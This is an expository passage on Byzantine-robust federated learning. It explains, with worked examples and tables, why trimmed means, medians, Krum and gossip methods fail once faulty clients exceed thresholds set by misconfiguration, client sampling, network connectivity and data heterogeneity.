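The rule fails here because all three faulty values lie on the same side of the correct ones. If one faulty client sent −1000 instead, the server would drop it along with 0.7 and the two 1000s, and the output would be 1.05. So a software error that affects three clients in the same way can do more harm than three unrelated errors.

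Chen and colleagues prove that underestimating f can make the error unbounded. For any estimate f̂ below f, there is a rule that withstands f̂ faulty clients but has no finite κ when f clients are faulty. Training with such a rule can diverge from any starting point and with any constant step size, even if the honest clients' loss is easy to minimise. The theorem does not imply that every rule fails once f exceeds f̂. The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median, for example, have no f̂ to set.

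Their experiment shows how much the setting can matter. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 16 clients whose data were nearly IID. Four of the clients were faulty and sent random numbers, and the server used a trimmed mean.

| f̂ | Entries in which a faulty value survives (estimate) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% |
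| 1 | 100% | 10% |
| 2 | 63% | 10% |
| 3 | 13% | 26% |
| 4 | 0% | 76% |
| 7 | 0% | 74% |

The middle column is calculated rather than measured, assuming that the random numbers are much larger than the honest values and equally likely to be positive or negative. At f̂ = 3, a faulty value then survives trimming only if all four faulty values for that entry have the same sign, which happens with probability 1/8. If the estimate is about right, errors in an eighth of the entries were enough to reduce accuracy from 76% to 26%.

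### Setting f̂ too high

An operator who does not know f could set f̂ to its maximum, which is nine for 20 clients. This is safer, but it makes the rule less accurate when fewer clients are faulty. Chen and colleagues prove that if f̂ is at least f, the robustness coefficient satisfies

κ ≥ f̂/(n − f − f̂).

The proof can reuse the example with 0s and 1s, now with f̂ clients sending 1. A rule configured to withstand f̂ faulty clients must again output 0. But if only f clients are faulty, the honest clients may include all f̂ that send 1, along with n − f − f̂ that send 0. The honest average is then f̂/(n − f), and dividing the squared error by the honest variance gives the bound.

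With 20 clients, two of them faulty, the bound is 2/16 = 0.125 at f̂ = 2 and 9/9 = 1 at f̂ = 9. Raising f̂ from 2 to 9 therefore makes the smallest possible worst-case squared error eight times as large. The bound is tight up to a constant factor, since the κ of Krum with NNM is at most 84 times the bound.

Training has a similar lower bound. For any rule designed to withstand f̂ faults, there are loss functions for which the squared honest gradient does not settle below f̂G²/(n − f − f̂), unless the model never moves. In the example that proves this, even the "faulty" clients follow the protocol. With n = 20, f = 2 and f̂ = 9, nine honest clients have their lowest loss at −1, while the other nine and the two "faulty" clients have theirs at 0. The best model for the honest clients is at −0.5. However, eleven clients send the same update, so a rule designed to withstand nine faults must return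 that update, and if training converges, it ends at 0.

Yang, Shi and Li (2025) found that performance falls as f̂ rises even when no client is faulty, and Chen and colleagues credit them for this case. Here κ is at least f̂/(n − f̂), and the trimmed mean reaches this bound. For 20 clients, the bound is 0.11 at f̂ = 2 and 0.82 at f̂ = 9.

These are bounds on error, so accuracy need not fall in proportion to them. The floor for training is also proportional to G², so it is small when clients' data are alike. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with nearly IID data and no faulty clients, raising f̂ from 0 to 7 reduced accuracy from 80.2% to 77.9%. With very unequal data, the same change reduced it from 65.6% to 43.4%.

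So if clients' data are alike, setting f̂ too high is much better than setting it too low. With four faulty clients and nearly IID data, accuracy fell by 50 percentage points when f̂ was one too low, but by less than two points when f̂ was three too high.

### Two experiments near the trim level

Nayak (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation*, varied the share of faulty clients while the trimmed mean always dropped 30% of the values at each end, or six out of 20. Twenty clients trained a model to sort 12,000 artificial records, designed to resemble fraud or clinical-risk cases, into two classes. The faulty clients sent updates that were reversed and twice as long.

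Accuracy stayed near its normal level until about 20% of clients were faulty. It then declined gradually, and the trimmed mean failed near 30%. The plain average fell more sharply, to 32% accuracy when 35% of clients were faulty. Always choosing the more common class would have given about 70% accuracy.

To see why the plain average gives its result, suppose every honest update were the same vector g. With six faulty clients, the average would be (14g − 12g)/20 = 0.1g, which still points in the right direction. With seven, it would be (13g − 14g)/20 = −0.05g, and the model would get worse with every round.

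The trimmed mean's failure is harder to explain by counting. With seven faulty clients, one faulty value would survive trimming in each entry along with seven honest ones, giving an average of (7g − 2g)/8 = 0.625g, so training would slow down but not reverse. The honest clients in this experiment had different data, which probably contributed to the failure. The result is consistent with a limit at the trim level, but one simulated dataset with unequal clients is weak evidence for the limit's exact location.

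*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference between a rule's nominal and actual setting more clearly. The paper's model, trained on simulated NASA data, predicts how many operating cycles an aircraft engine has left before it fails. In one experiment, two of six clients sent reversed and greatly enlarged updates. The table shows the root-mean-square error of the predictions, averaged over five runs.

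| Rule | Error in cycles |
|---|---|
| Average, no faulty clients | 16.5 |
| Krum, f̂ = 1 | 20.6 |
| Krum, f̂ = 2 | 20.8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 37.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 84.0 |

The trimmed mean was set to drop a quarter of the values at each end. A quarter of six values is 1.5, which the server rounded down to one, so the rule could withstand only one faulty client. When both faulty values were at the same end, one of them stayed in the average.

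The median of six numbers is the average of the third and fourth largest. With two faulty values at one end, these are the two honest values closest to them. The median therefore stays within the honest range but is biased towards the faulty end. This may explain why it did better than the trimmed mean but much worse than Krum.

Krum worked even at f̂ = 1, although two clients were faulty. At that setting, it scores each update by its distances to three neighbours, and each of the four honest clients had exactly three honest neighbours. Setting f̂ = 2 matched the number of faulty clients, but Krum's original guarantee then requires at least seven clients, and there were only six.

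Mitra and colleagues also ran a version with four clients, two of them faulty. Krum's error averaged 24.0 cycles and varied widely between runs, while the trimmed mean and the median both reached 84.0. Krum's success depended on the kind of fault. If the two faulty clients had sent the same vector, they would have had the lowest score, but each one enlarged its own update, which would usually leave the two far apart.

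The honest clients' data differed in this study too. Half the clients had engines with one type of fault, and the other half had engines with two. But the rounding problem would also arise with IID data.

### When a round includes too many faulty clients

Large systems rarely use every client in every round, because devices lose their connection or run low on battery, and sending updates uses a lot of bandwidth. If the server samples clients, the aggregation rule receives updates only from that sample, where the faulty share can be much larger than in the whole population.

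Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, calculate how often this happens. If f of n clients are faulty and the server samples k of them at random, the chance that exactly i of the sampled clients are faulty is

P(i) = C(f, i) · C(n − f, k − i) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the hypergeometric distribution.

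Suppose 20 of 100 clients are faulty and the server samples ten each round. There are C(20, 5) = 15,504 ways to choose five faulty clients and C(80, 5) = 24,040,016 ways to choose five honest ones. Dividing the product by C(100, 10), which is about 17.3 trillion, gives a 2.15% chance that exactly five of the ten are faulty. The chance is 0.35% for six faulty clients, 0.04% for seven, and much smaller for eight or more, so at least half the sample is faulty in about 2.5% of rounds.

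Over many rounds, this becomes almost certain. If it has probability P in each round and the rounds are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in W rounds is 1 − (1 − P)^W. For 200 rounds, this chance is about 99.4%, and the expected number of such rounds is about five.

| Clients sampled from 100, 20 of them faulty | Rounds with at least half faulty | Chance of at least one in 200 rounds |
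|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 99.4% |
| 20 | 0.065% | 12% |
| More than 40 | 0% | 0% |

The last row is zero because 20 faulty clients can't make up half of a sample larger than 40.

Setting f̂ too low makes the problem worse. Since 20% of the clients are faulty, a sample of ten contains two faulty clients on average, and an operator might therefore set f̂ = 2. The number of faulty clients would then exceed f̂ in about 32% of rounds, compared with 2.5% for f̂ = 4, the highest setting for ten clients.

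Sampling more clients usually lowers the risk that at least half the sample is faulty, but Maric and Abbas point out that it can also raise it. The chance is 20% with one sampled client, rises to 36% with two, because one faulty client is then half the sample, and drops to 10% with three.

The calculation also assumes that all clients are equally likely to take part. If the faulty clients in this example take part twice as often as the honest ones, they make up about a third of participants on average instead of a fifth. Rounds may not be independent either. When clients connect through satellites, for instance, the same group may be available for several rounds in a row.

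A round in which half the updates are faulty has no guarantee, but it does not necessarily ruin the model. As Maric and Abbas emphasise, the outcome also depends on what the faulty clients send, how much the honest updates vary and what state the model is in. A small error may disappear in later rounds, but a single huge update can move the model so far that it does not recover.

### Counting the absent clients

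Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2026), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, tested robust rules with 25 clients, five of them faulty. When each client had a 10% chance of taking part in a round, an average of 2.5 did. At that rate, faulty participants outnumber honest ones in about 7% of rounds. At a 50% chance, they do so in only about one round in 2,200.

The first experiments used two standard training methods that applied a robust rule only to the current participants. On CIFAR-10 with 10% participation, both methods collapsed during the first pass through the data. On MNIST with 50% participation, they collapsed by the fourth pass. This happened with both IID and unequal data. However, the MNIST curves end at the first round with a faulty majority, so they do not show whether the models could have recovered.

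Otsuka and colleagues propose to solve this by including the absent clients in every aggregation. Each participating client sends its *momentum*, a running average of its recent gradients that is less noisy than a single gradient. The server stores the latest momentum from every client. In each round, it applies the robust rule to the new vectors from participants and the stored vectors from everyone else. Five faulty clients then always account for five of the 25 vectors, even when most of a round's participants are faulty.

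Stored vectors go out of date, so the server multiplies them by 1 − αp each round, where p is the chance that a client takes part and α is the weight of a new gradient. With α = 1 and p = 0.1, a stored vector loses 10% of its length per round and about 65% over ten rounds. This gives ordinary momentum with a weight of αp when averaged over the random sampling. Leaving the stored vectors unchanged would give the same average with more random variation. The method requires no extra communication, but the server has to store one vector per client.

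Otsuka and colleagues prove that the error left after long training does not grow as participation falls. The proof requires the faulty fraction to be below one half and also below

1/(60c(B² + α(1 − p))),

where c is a constant that describes the error of the aggregation rule and B again measures honest disagreement. If all clients take part and B is zero, the second condition disappears and the limit is again one half.

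With partial participation, the proven limit can be very low. Otsuka and colleagues give an example with c = 10, α = 1 and B = 0, in which the limit is 1/(600(1 − p)). At 10% participation, this is about 0.19%, so the guarantee would not cover even one faulty client among 25. They call the condition mild because it does not approach zero as participation falls, but in this example the limit is still about a hundredth of the 20% they tested. A smaller α raises the limit, for example to about 18.5% at α = 0.01, and the theorem uses a small α for long training with noisy gradients.

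The term α(1 − p) probably reflects differences in the age of clients' stored gradients, which remain even when their data are alike. If one honest client has just sent a new gradient and another has not taken part for 20 rounds, their stored vectors will differ, which makes faulty vectors harder to detect.

In the experiments, the method had the highest final accuracy in most settings, but it did poorly with some aggregation rules. Otsuka and colleagues attribute the poor results to participation and faults together exceeding those rules' breakdown points. However, the faulty share of the vectors was always 20%, so the number of faulty vectors alone cannot fully explain the results. The extra variation between honest vectors may also contribute.

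Otsuka and colleagues argue that other approaches are less practical. A method by Malinovsky and others (2024) tolerates rounds in which most clients are faulty, but it requires large batches or gradients computed on all of a client's data. Allouah, Farhadkhani and others (2024) work out how many clients must take part. Their guarantee, according to Chen and colleagues, requires the rule to withstand a larger share of faulty clients than the population contains, which leaves some margin for samples with a higher faulty share.

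### Training without a server

In *peer-to-peer* training, clients have no server and exchange models with their neighbours in a network. Most of a client's neighbours can therefore be faulty even if very few clients in the whole network are. For example, if 10 of 1,000 clients are faulty but three of them are among one client's five neighbours, the median of those neighbours' models does not protect that client.

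In the basic method, called *gossip*, each client repeatedly moves its model a little towards its neighbours' models. If all clients are honest and the network is connected, all models approach the overall average. The clients need this step even if their data are alike, because training on random batches makes their models drift apart.

*Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) derives a limit from b, the largest number of faulty neighbours that any honest client has, and μ₂, the *algebraic connectivity* of the network formed by the honest clients alone. μ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of that network's Laplacian, a matrix that has each client's number of links on the diagonal and −1 for every pair of linked clients. It is zero if the honest clients form separate groups with no links between them, and it tends to grow as links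 are added.

They call a method robust if it brings the honest clients' models closer, on average, to the honest mean. Their theorem says that no guarantee based on b and μ₂ is possible unless

2b < μ₂.

In a fully connected network, the connectivity μ₂ is the number of honest clients, and b is the number of faulty ones. The condition requires more than twice as many honest clients as faulty ones, so fewer than one third of all clients may be faulty.

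The limit is lower than one half partly because a faulty client can send different models to different neighbours. Suppose two honest clients hold the values 0 and 1, and a faulty client reports −1 to the first and 2 to the second. The first client receives 1 and −1 and cannot tell which is honest, so moving towards either could take it farther from the honest average. The second client receives 0 and 2 and has the same problem. If both clients keep their values to be safe, they never get closer to their average of 0.5.

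Sparse networks can have much lower limits. For example, suppose 20 honest hospitals are split into two regions of ten, and each hospital is linked to all the others in its region and to one in the other region. μ₂ is only 2 because the two regions are weakly connected. A single faulty client linked to all 20 hospitals makes b = 1, which is enough to violate the condition, even though fewer than 5% of the clients are faulty and each hospital has ten honest neighbours.

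The local links don't help the two regions agree. Each hospital has only one honest link to the other region, and a faulty neighbour can counteract it. If each hospital had three such links, μ₂ would be 6, and the condition would allow two faulty neighbours per hospital. Gaucher and colleagues show that, in general, adding honest neighbours does not raise the limit unless it also raises μ₂.

A method may still work on a network that violates the condition. The theorem establishes only that every method fails on at least one network with the given b and μ₂. A guarantee based on other properties of a particular network might allow more faulty clients. Their location also matters, since the same number can do more harm clustered around one client than spread across the network.

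Practical methods require stricter conditions than the theoretical limit does. Gaucher and colleagues analyse one rule that drops the b neighbours whose models differ most from the client's own, and another that shortens the largest differences instead.

| Method | Condition | Limit if fully connected |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 2b < μ₂ | 1/3 |
| Shortening the largest differences | 4b < μ₂ | 1/5 |
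| Dropping the largest differences | 8b < μ₂ | 1/9 |

A version of the shortening rule reaches the best possible limit, but it requires knowing which clients are honest. Nobody has found a practical rule that reaches this limit. Still, one fifth is a large improvement on an earlier guarantee that Gaucher and colleagues cite, whose limit shrinks as the network grows. For a fully connected network with 100 honest clients, that earlier limit is about 1%.

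Repeated exchanges bring the honest models closer together, but they also give faulty clients more chances to shift the value the models agree on. With the shortening rule in a fully connected network, the bound on the squared shift is eight times the initial variance of the honest models when 11% of clients are faulty, and about 236 times when 18% are. The guarantee is nearly useless at that point, though the actual shift may be much smaller.

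A stricter definition of success would lower the limit much further. It could require the honest clients to agree on a weighted average of their starting models, with no negative weights. Gaucher and colleagues note that repeated exchanges cannot guarantee this for models with d parameters if f clients are faulty and there are fewer than (d + 2)f + 1 clients in total. For a model with a million parameters, tolerating one faulty client would require more than a million clients. Their own definition only requires the honest models to get closer to their average, so its limit does not depend on the size of the model.

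## Why do differences between clients' data lower the threshold?

Suppose ten hospitals train a model together, and one of its parameters, θ, matters only for a rare disease. Eight of the hospitals never see this disease, so their gradients for θ are always zero. The best value of θ is 0 according to hospital 9's records and 50 according to hospital 10's. One of these two hospitals is faulty, but both send updates unlike the other eight hospitals', so the server cannot tell which one it is.

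The coordinate-wise median would output zero in every round and never change θ. The plain average would settle at 25, halfway between the two hospitals' values. The correct value may be either 0 or 50, so no rule can guarantee an error below 25. The faulty hospital could also have claimed 5,000, so one faulty client out of ten can cause an error of any size, although most robust rules nominally withstand four out of ten.

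If all nine honest hospitals treated the disease, they would send similar updates and the faulty hospital's update would stand out. Here only one honest hospital has relevant data, so one faulty hospital can cancel out its update. To say how far the limit drops in general, we need a measure of how much honest clients' updates differ.

### Measuring the disagreement

The simplest assumption is *G-gradient dissimilarity*. It requires the variance of the honest gradients to be at most G² at every θ:

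(1/(n − f)) Σᵢ ‖∇ℒᵢ(θ) − ∇ℒ(θ)‖² ≤ G².

The sum runs over the n − f honest clients, ℒᵢ is the loss of client i, and ℒ is the honest clients' average loss.

In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues show that this assumption fails even for least-squares regression with two honest clients. The model predicts y as θx. Client 1 has a single record with x = 1 and y = 0, and client 2 has a single record with x = 0 and y = 1. With the loss ½(θx − y)², client 1's gradient is θ, and client 2's is always 0 because θ doesn't affect its prediction. The average gradient is θ/2, each client differs from it by θ/2, and the variance is θ²/4. The variance is 25 at θ = 10 and 250,000 at θ = 1,000, so no fixed G² can bound it for every θ.

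But the average gradient grows too. *(G,B)-gradient dissimilarity*, a condition that researchers already used for federated learning without faulty clients, takes this into account:

(1/(n − f)) Σᵢ ‖∇ℒᵢ(θ) − ∇ℒ(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇ℒ(θ)‖².

In the example, the squared average gradient is also θ²/4, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1. When B = 0, the condition reduces to G-gradient dissimilarity.

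The average gradient is zero at the best model, so G² must be at least as large as the variance there.

To picture B, suppose a share p of the honest clients send the same gradient g and the others send zero. The average is then pg and the variance is p(1 − p)‖g‖². Dividing the variance by the squared norm of the average gives (1 − p)/p, which is the smallest B² that works if G is zero. If half of the honest clients send g, B² is 1. In the rare-disease example, only one of the nine honest hospitals has relevant data, so B² is 8.

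For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues also give a formula for a B that is always large enough:

B² = 2L_max/μ − 1.

Here L_max is the largest curvature of any honest client's loss, and μ is roughly the smallest curvature of the average loss. The formula can overestimate B² considerably. In the two-client example, L_max is 1 and μ is ½, so the formula gives B² = 3, although B² = 1 is enough. The formula never gives a B² below 1, even when the clients have identical data and the true B is 0.

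### The limit 1/(2 + B²)

Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error for every problem that satisfies (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

The error is again the final model's excess loss for the honest clients. The theorem applies when G is above zero and the average loss is smooth and strongly convex, which means that its curvature lies between two positive constants.

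| B² | Share of honest clients that carry the gradient | Limit | Most faulty clients among 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | 1/2 | 9 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 6 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 8 | 1/9 | 1/10 | 1 |

The share in the table applies to the simple case in which some honest clients carry the gradient and the others send zero. Training then breaks down once there are as many faulty clients as honest clients that carry the gradient. Of the n − f honest clients, p(n − f) carry the gradient, with p = 1/(1 + B²). Setting f equal to p(n − f) gives f/n = 1/(2 + B²).

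The proof uses three groups of clients with quadratic losses.

| Clients | Loss of each client | Lowest at |
|---|---|---|
| f steep clients at z | (α/2)‖θ − z‖² | z |
| n − 2f shallow clients | ‖θ‖²/(2K) | 0 |
| f steep clients at 0 | (α/2)‖θ‖² | 0 |

The number α sets the curvature of the steep losses, and a large K makes the shallow losses nearly flat. The shallow clients and one of the two steep groups are honest. The other steep group is faulty, but its members behave exactly as honest clients with such losses would. The server receives the same messages whichever steep group is faulty, so it has to return the same model in both cases.

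If the steep clients at 0 are honest, the best model is 0. If the steep clients at z are honest, the best model is

fα/(fα + (n − 2f)/K) · z,

which approaches z as K grows. Whatever the server returns, it misses one of these two models by at least half the distance between them.

It remains to check how large z can be, since a z that violated (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity would prove nothing about problems that satisfy it. The calculation is short for three clients, one of each kind, with θ a single number, α = 1 and B = 1. One faulty client out of three is exactly at the limit. If the steep client at z is honest, the two honest gradients are θ − z and θ/K. For two numbers, the variance is a quarter of their squared difference, and the squared average is a quarter of their squared sum. The condition therefore becomes

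(θ − z − θ/K)² ≤ 4G² + (θ − z + θ/K)²,

which simplifies to θ(z − θ) ≤ KG². The left side is largest at θ = z/2, where it equals z²/4. So the condition holds for every θ as long as z is at most 2G√K. If the steep client at 0 is honest instead, the gradients are θ and θ/K, and the condition holds even with G = 0.

Nothing limits K, so nothing limits z. The table shows what happens with G = 1 and the largest z that each K allows.

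| K | z | Best model if the client at z is honest | Error no algorithm can avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.125 |
| 100 | 20 | 19.8 | 24.8 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 199.98 | 2,500 |

The last column is the excess loss if the server chooses the midpoint between the two possible best models, which is the safest choice. The rare-disease example is the extreme case in which K is infinite and the other eight hospitals' losses are flat.

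With a smaller B, the same three clients cannot cause unlimited error. For very large θ, the condition requires (K − 1)/(K + 1) to be at most B. At B = 0.5, K can be at most 3, which also limits z. One faulty client out of three is about 33%, below the limit on f/n for this B, which is 1/2.25, or about 44%. In general, B restricts how much the honest clients' curvatures can differ, and G restricts how far apart their minima can be. Once f/n reaches 1/(2 + B²), B no longer restricts the curvatures in this construction, and the minima can move apart without limit.

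Below the limit, Allouah and colleagues prove that the error an algorithm can guarantee is at least

(1/(8μ)) · fG²/(n − (2 + B²)f),

where μ is the smallest curvature that the average loss may have. With four faulty clients out of 20, the fraction in this bound is G²/3 if B² is 0 and G² if B² is 2. The same number of faulty clients therefore causes at least three times as much unavoidable error, and the bound grows without limit as f/n approaches the threshold.

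The argument holds whatever the clients upload. Even if each client sent a complete description of its loss function, the server would still have to choose between the same two explanations. Therefore, neither a better aggregation rule nor more training rounds can raise the limit for a given B.

### What a real rule is guaranteed to withstand

A proof that no method works above some fraction of dishonest clients leaves open whether any method works below it. Allouah and colleagues therefore also analyse gradient descent with a robust aggregation rule, where each honest client computes its gradient on all its data.

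Suppose the server takes a step of size 1/L, where L is the largest curvature of the honest clients' average loss. If the rule outputs R, the loss falls by at least

(‖∇ℒ(θ)‖² − ‖R − ∇ℒ(θ)‖²)/(2L).

The step is thus certain to help if the rule's error is smaller than the honest gradient itself. By the definition of κ, the rule's squared error is at most κG² + κB²‖∇ℒ(θ)‖² under (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity. Inserting this bound gives a guaranteed improvement of

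((1 − κB²)‖∇ℒ(θ)‖² − κG²)/(2L).

If κB² is 1 or more, this expression is never positive. The permitted error grows at least as fast as the gradient, so the proof cannot guarantee progress however bad the current model is. If κB² is below 1, training makes progress until the squared gradient falls to about κG²/(1 − κB²). Over T rounds, the guarantee is

(1/T) Σₜ ‖∇ℒ(θₜ)‖² ≤ κG²/(1 − κB²) + 2L(ℒ(θ₀) − ℒ*)/((1 − κB²)T),

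where θ₀ is the starting model and ℒ* the lowest possible loss.

The second term also shows that heterogeneity can slow training. At κB² = 0.9, the term takes ten times as many rounds to shrink to a given size as at κB² = 0. Allouah and colleagues saw this kind of slowdown in an experiment, but it is an open question whether every robust method must have it.

No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). If a rule reached this value, κB² < 1 would be equivalent to f/n < 1/(2 + B²), and the remaining error would match the lower bound up to a constant. This is why Allouah and colleagues call their result tight. However, they know of no rule with such a small κ.

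Suppose instead that a rule has κ = c · f/(n − 2f), with c at least 1. The condition κB² < 1 becomes cB²f < n − 2f, or

f/n < 1/(2 + cB²).

The guaranteed limit therefore depends on both the rule and the data. For Krum with nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM), the best-known upper bound mentioned earlier corresponds to c = 56. For the trimmed mean, c grows with the faulty fraction, but κB² < 1 is still easy to solve using the proven upper bound on κ.

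| B² | No algorithm has a guarantee from | Trimmed mean has one below | Krum with NNM has one below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 11.3% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 25% | 6.7% | 0.9% |
| 8 | 10% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The coordinate-wise median does even worse. Its κ is at least 0.9 with only one faulty client out of 20, so the guarantee does not apply in that case when B² = 2.

These figures are a poor basis for choosing a rule, because they come from upper bounds on κ that may be far too high. In the MNIST comparison described earlier, Krum with NNM was much more accurate than the trimmed mean alone. More importantly, κB² < 1 is only a sufficient condition, so training may still succeed when it doesn't hold. For the trimmed mean at B² = 2, the theory doesn't establish whether training succeeds when between 6.7% and 25% of clients are Byzantine.

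An experiment by Allouah and colleagues shows how wide this gap can be. They trained a least-squares model with seven honest clients, each with a single record, and three faulty ones. The server used the trimmed mean with NNM, and training converged under all four kinds of fault they tried. The proven κ for this combination is about 30, so the guarantee requires B² below about 0.033. The formula for B² never gives less than 1, so the theorem with its proven constants does not explain why training converged.

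In another experiment, Allouah and colleagues got a more realistic bound by measuring κ instead, as the largest ratio of the rule's squared error to the honest variance in any round. With 20 honest clients, the bound was a good guide to the actual error when few clients were faulty. When more than a quarter were faulty, it exceeded the loss at the start of training, so it was not useful. They attribute this to the constants in the proof.

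### Noise averages out, but heterogeneity does not

Random batches make honest updates differ even when data are IID, which makes faulty updates harder to detect. Heterogeneous data also make honest updates differ, but the methods that reduce batch noise don't reduce this variation.

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, separate the two effects. They let σ² be an upper bound on the variance of the noise in one client's gradient, and calculate the error that can remain after long training. Leaving out constant factors, they obtain:

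| Method | Remaining squared gradient | If data are IID |
|---|---|---|
| Random batches, no momentum | κ(σ² + G²)/(1 − κB²) | κσ² |
| Random batches with momentum | κG²/(1 − κB²) | 0 |

Each round, a client updates its momentum by multiplying the old value by β and adding 1 − β times the new gradient. The noise in different batches points in different directions, so much of it cancels. If the noise is independent from round to round, β = 0.9 reduces its variance to 1/19 of the original, and β = 0.99 reduces it to 1/199. The variance approaches zero only as β approaches 1.

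A children's hospital's gradient also differs from the average because its patients are children in every round. The difference therefore keeps pointing in much the same direction, and a running average doesn't remove it, however long the client averages.

*Variance reduction* has the same limitation. It uses extra information, such as an earlier gradient computed on all of the client's data, to bring a batch gradient closer to the client's exact gradient. At best, every honest client sends its exact gradient. But clients already do this in the analysis by Allouah and colleagues, and an error of κG²/(1 − κB²) remains. According to Ruan and colleagues, Gupta and others (2025) found the same error for a method that combines exact gradients with momentum.

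Ruan and colleagues cite a result by Shi and others (2025) that a class of methods cannot avoid this error when B is zero, where it is proportional to κG². They then prove that κG²/(1 − κB²) is unavoidable for general B, both with and without momentum.

Heterogeneity also makes noise more harmful. With κ = 0.4 and B² = 2, 1 − κB² is 0.2, so without momentum the noise contributes five times as much error as it would with B = 0. Momentum removes this contribution, but the guarantee still requires κB² to be below a limit. Without momentum, that limit also depends on the step size. For steps of at most δ/L, Ruan and colleagues require κB² to be below (1 − 4δ)/(1 + 2δ), which is 0.5 for δ = 0.1 and 0.94 for δ = 0.01. Smaller steps therefore raise the limit towards 1, but not above it.

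### A worst case over a class of problems

The limit 1/(2 + B²) applies to the whole class of problems with a given G and B. When that fraction of clients is faulty, at least one problem in the class becomes impossible to solve, but others may remain solvable. In the proof, the faulty clients behave exactly like honest clients with different data, which a client with a broken sensor is unlikely to do.

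One set of clients can satisfy the condition with many pairs of G and B, since a larger B usually allows a smaller G. In logistic regression on images, for example, pixel values are bounded, so the differences between clients' gradients are bounded too, and the condition holds with B = 0 and a large G. The guarantee then extends to one half, although the error it permits may be so large that the model is useless. Allouah and colleagues used logistic regression when they observed a collapse beyond one quarter on MNIST, so 1/(2 + B²) does not by itself predict that collapse, although they present their theorem as a formal justification for it.

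They estimated G and B for MNIST from the honest gradients at 101 points on a line between the best model and a very distant one. For each number of faulty clients, they chose the pair that gave the smallest error bound, considering only values of B for which that number was within the limit. These estimates therefore cannot test where the limit lies either, but they do show that the bound with B is much smaller than the bound with G alone.

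### Why regression can still tolerate almost half

Toso and colleagues derive G and B from a statistical model instead of assuming values for them. In the linear version, the target of honest client i is θᵢ*x plus noise, where θᵢ* is that client's true parameter. These parameters may differ between clients, but the clients' input features must be uncorrelated and have the same scale.

Under these assumptions, client i's exact gradient is 2(θ − θᵢ*), and the average gradient is 2(θ − θ̄*), where θ̄* is the mean of the true parameters. Subtracting the average from client i's gradient cancels θ and leaves 2(θ̄* − θᵢ*), so the clients' gradients differ by the same amount at every model. B is therefore 0, and G² is four times the variance of the true parameters.

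With finite batches, B is not quite zero. In a batch of τ records, the features are slightly correlated by chance, and by a different amount for each client. This gives the clients' losses slightly different curvatures, so the clients' disagreement grows with distance from the best model. Toso and colleagues show that B² is proportional to 1/τ, up to logarithmic factors, so doubling the batch roughly halves it.

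The convergence guarantee for faulty fractions below one half holds for any finite κ if τ is large enough. The required τ grows in proportion to κ once κ exceeds about 1. Larger batches satisfy the condition κB² < 1 by reducing B², although Toso and colleagues describe this as removing the condition.

Allouah and colleagues' proof of a lower limit relies on honest clients whose curvatures differ, with some steep losses and others almost flat. In the linear model of Toso and colleagues, every honest client's loss has the same curvature, apart from sampling error. In the three-client example, equal curvatures mean K = 1 and B = 0. Then z can be at most 2G, so the faulty client cannot push the two possible best models arbitrarily far apart. The regression problems that Toso and colleagues study therefore exclude the cases that make training impossible below one half. For B = 0, Allouah and colleagues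 also put the limit at one half, so the two results agree where they overlap.

The nonlinear version works for a similar reason. The honest clients' true functions may differ, but all their inputs must come from the same distribution. Subtracting the average gradient from a client's gradient therefore cancels the model's prediction, as it cancelled θ before. The remainder depends on the differences between the true functions and on how strongly the prediction changes with the parameters, which Toso and colleagues assume to be bounded. They also assume that the average gradient is large whenever the loss is far above its minimum.

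Real clients may not meet these assumptions. The two clients in the least-squares example do not, because x is always 1 for one and always 0 for the other. Toso and colleagues note that *whitening*, which rescales the features and removes correlations between them, can produce the required inputs if their covariance is known and invertible. However, if each hospital whitens its data separately, a shared parameter no longer has the same meaning everywhere. For example, if blood pressure has a standard deviation of 8 units at one hospital and 20 at another, a parameter for the effect of one standard deviation would describe the effect of an 8-unit change at the first hospital and a 20-unit change at the second.

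Some error may also remain after convergence, because the bound includes a term that more data does not reduce. This term is proportional to κ times the variance of the clients' true parameters. With 49% of clients faulty, κ is at least 24.5, so the guarantee also requires about 25 times as many records per batch as it does when κ is below 1.

Every round needs new records, so 1,000 rounds with batches of 500 would take 500,000 records per client. A hospital with a fixed dataset would reuse the same records, so the chance differences in curvature would persist from round to round. Toso and colleagues leave this case to future work and report no experiments.

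## Why is the collapse abrupt?

Accuracy may drop from near normal to the level of guessing when only one or two more clients fail. The fraction of clients at which training can fail does not explain why the drop is abrupt, but four effects can make it steep: the worst-case error grows very quickly near the limit, errors compound over many rounds, some aggregation rules switch from one group of clients to another, and accuracy does not fall much until the error is large. Each effect follows from a proof or a simple calculation. They plausibly cause the collapses seen in experiments, but this has not been established.

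### The error bound grows without limit

Allouah and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error below a constant multiple of f/(n − (2 + B²)f). With 20 clients and B² = 2, the denominator is 20 − 4f.

| Faulty clients | Denominator | Factor in the error bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | unbounded |

Each additional faulty client subtracts 4 from the denominator, which changes the factor little when the denominator is 16 but a lot when it is 4. The second faulty client adds about 0.1 to the factor, the fourth adds about 0.6, and the fifth removes the guarantee.

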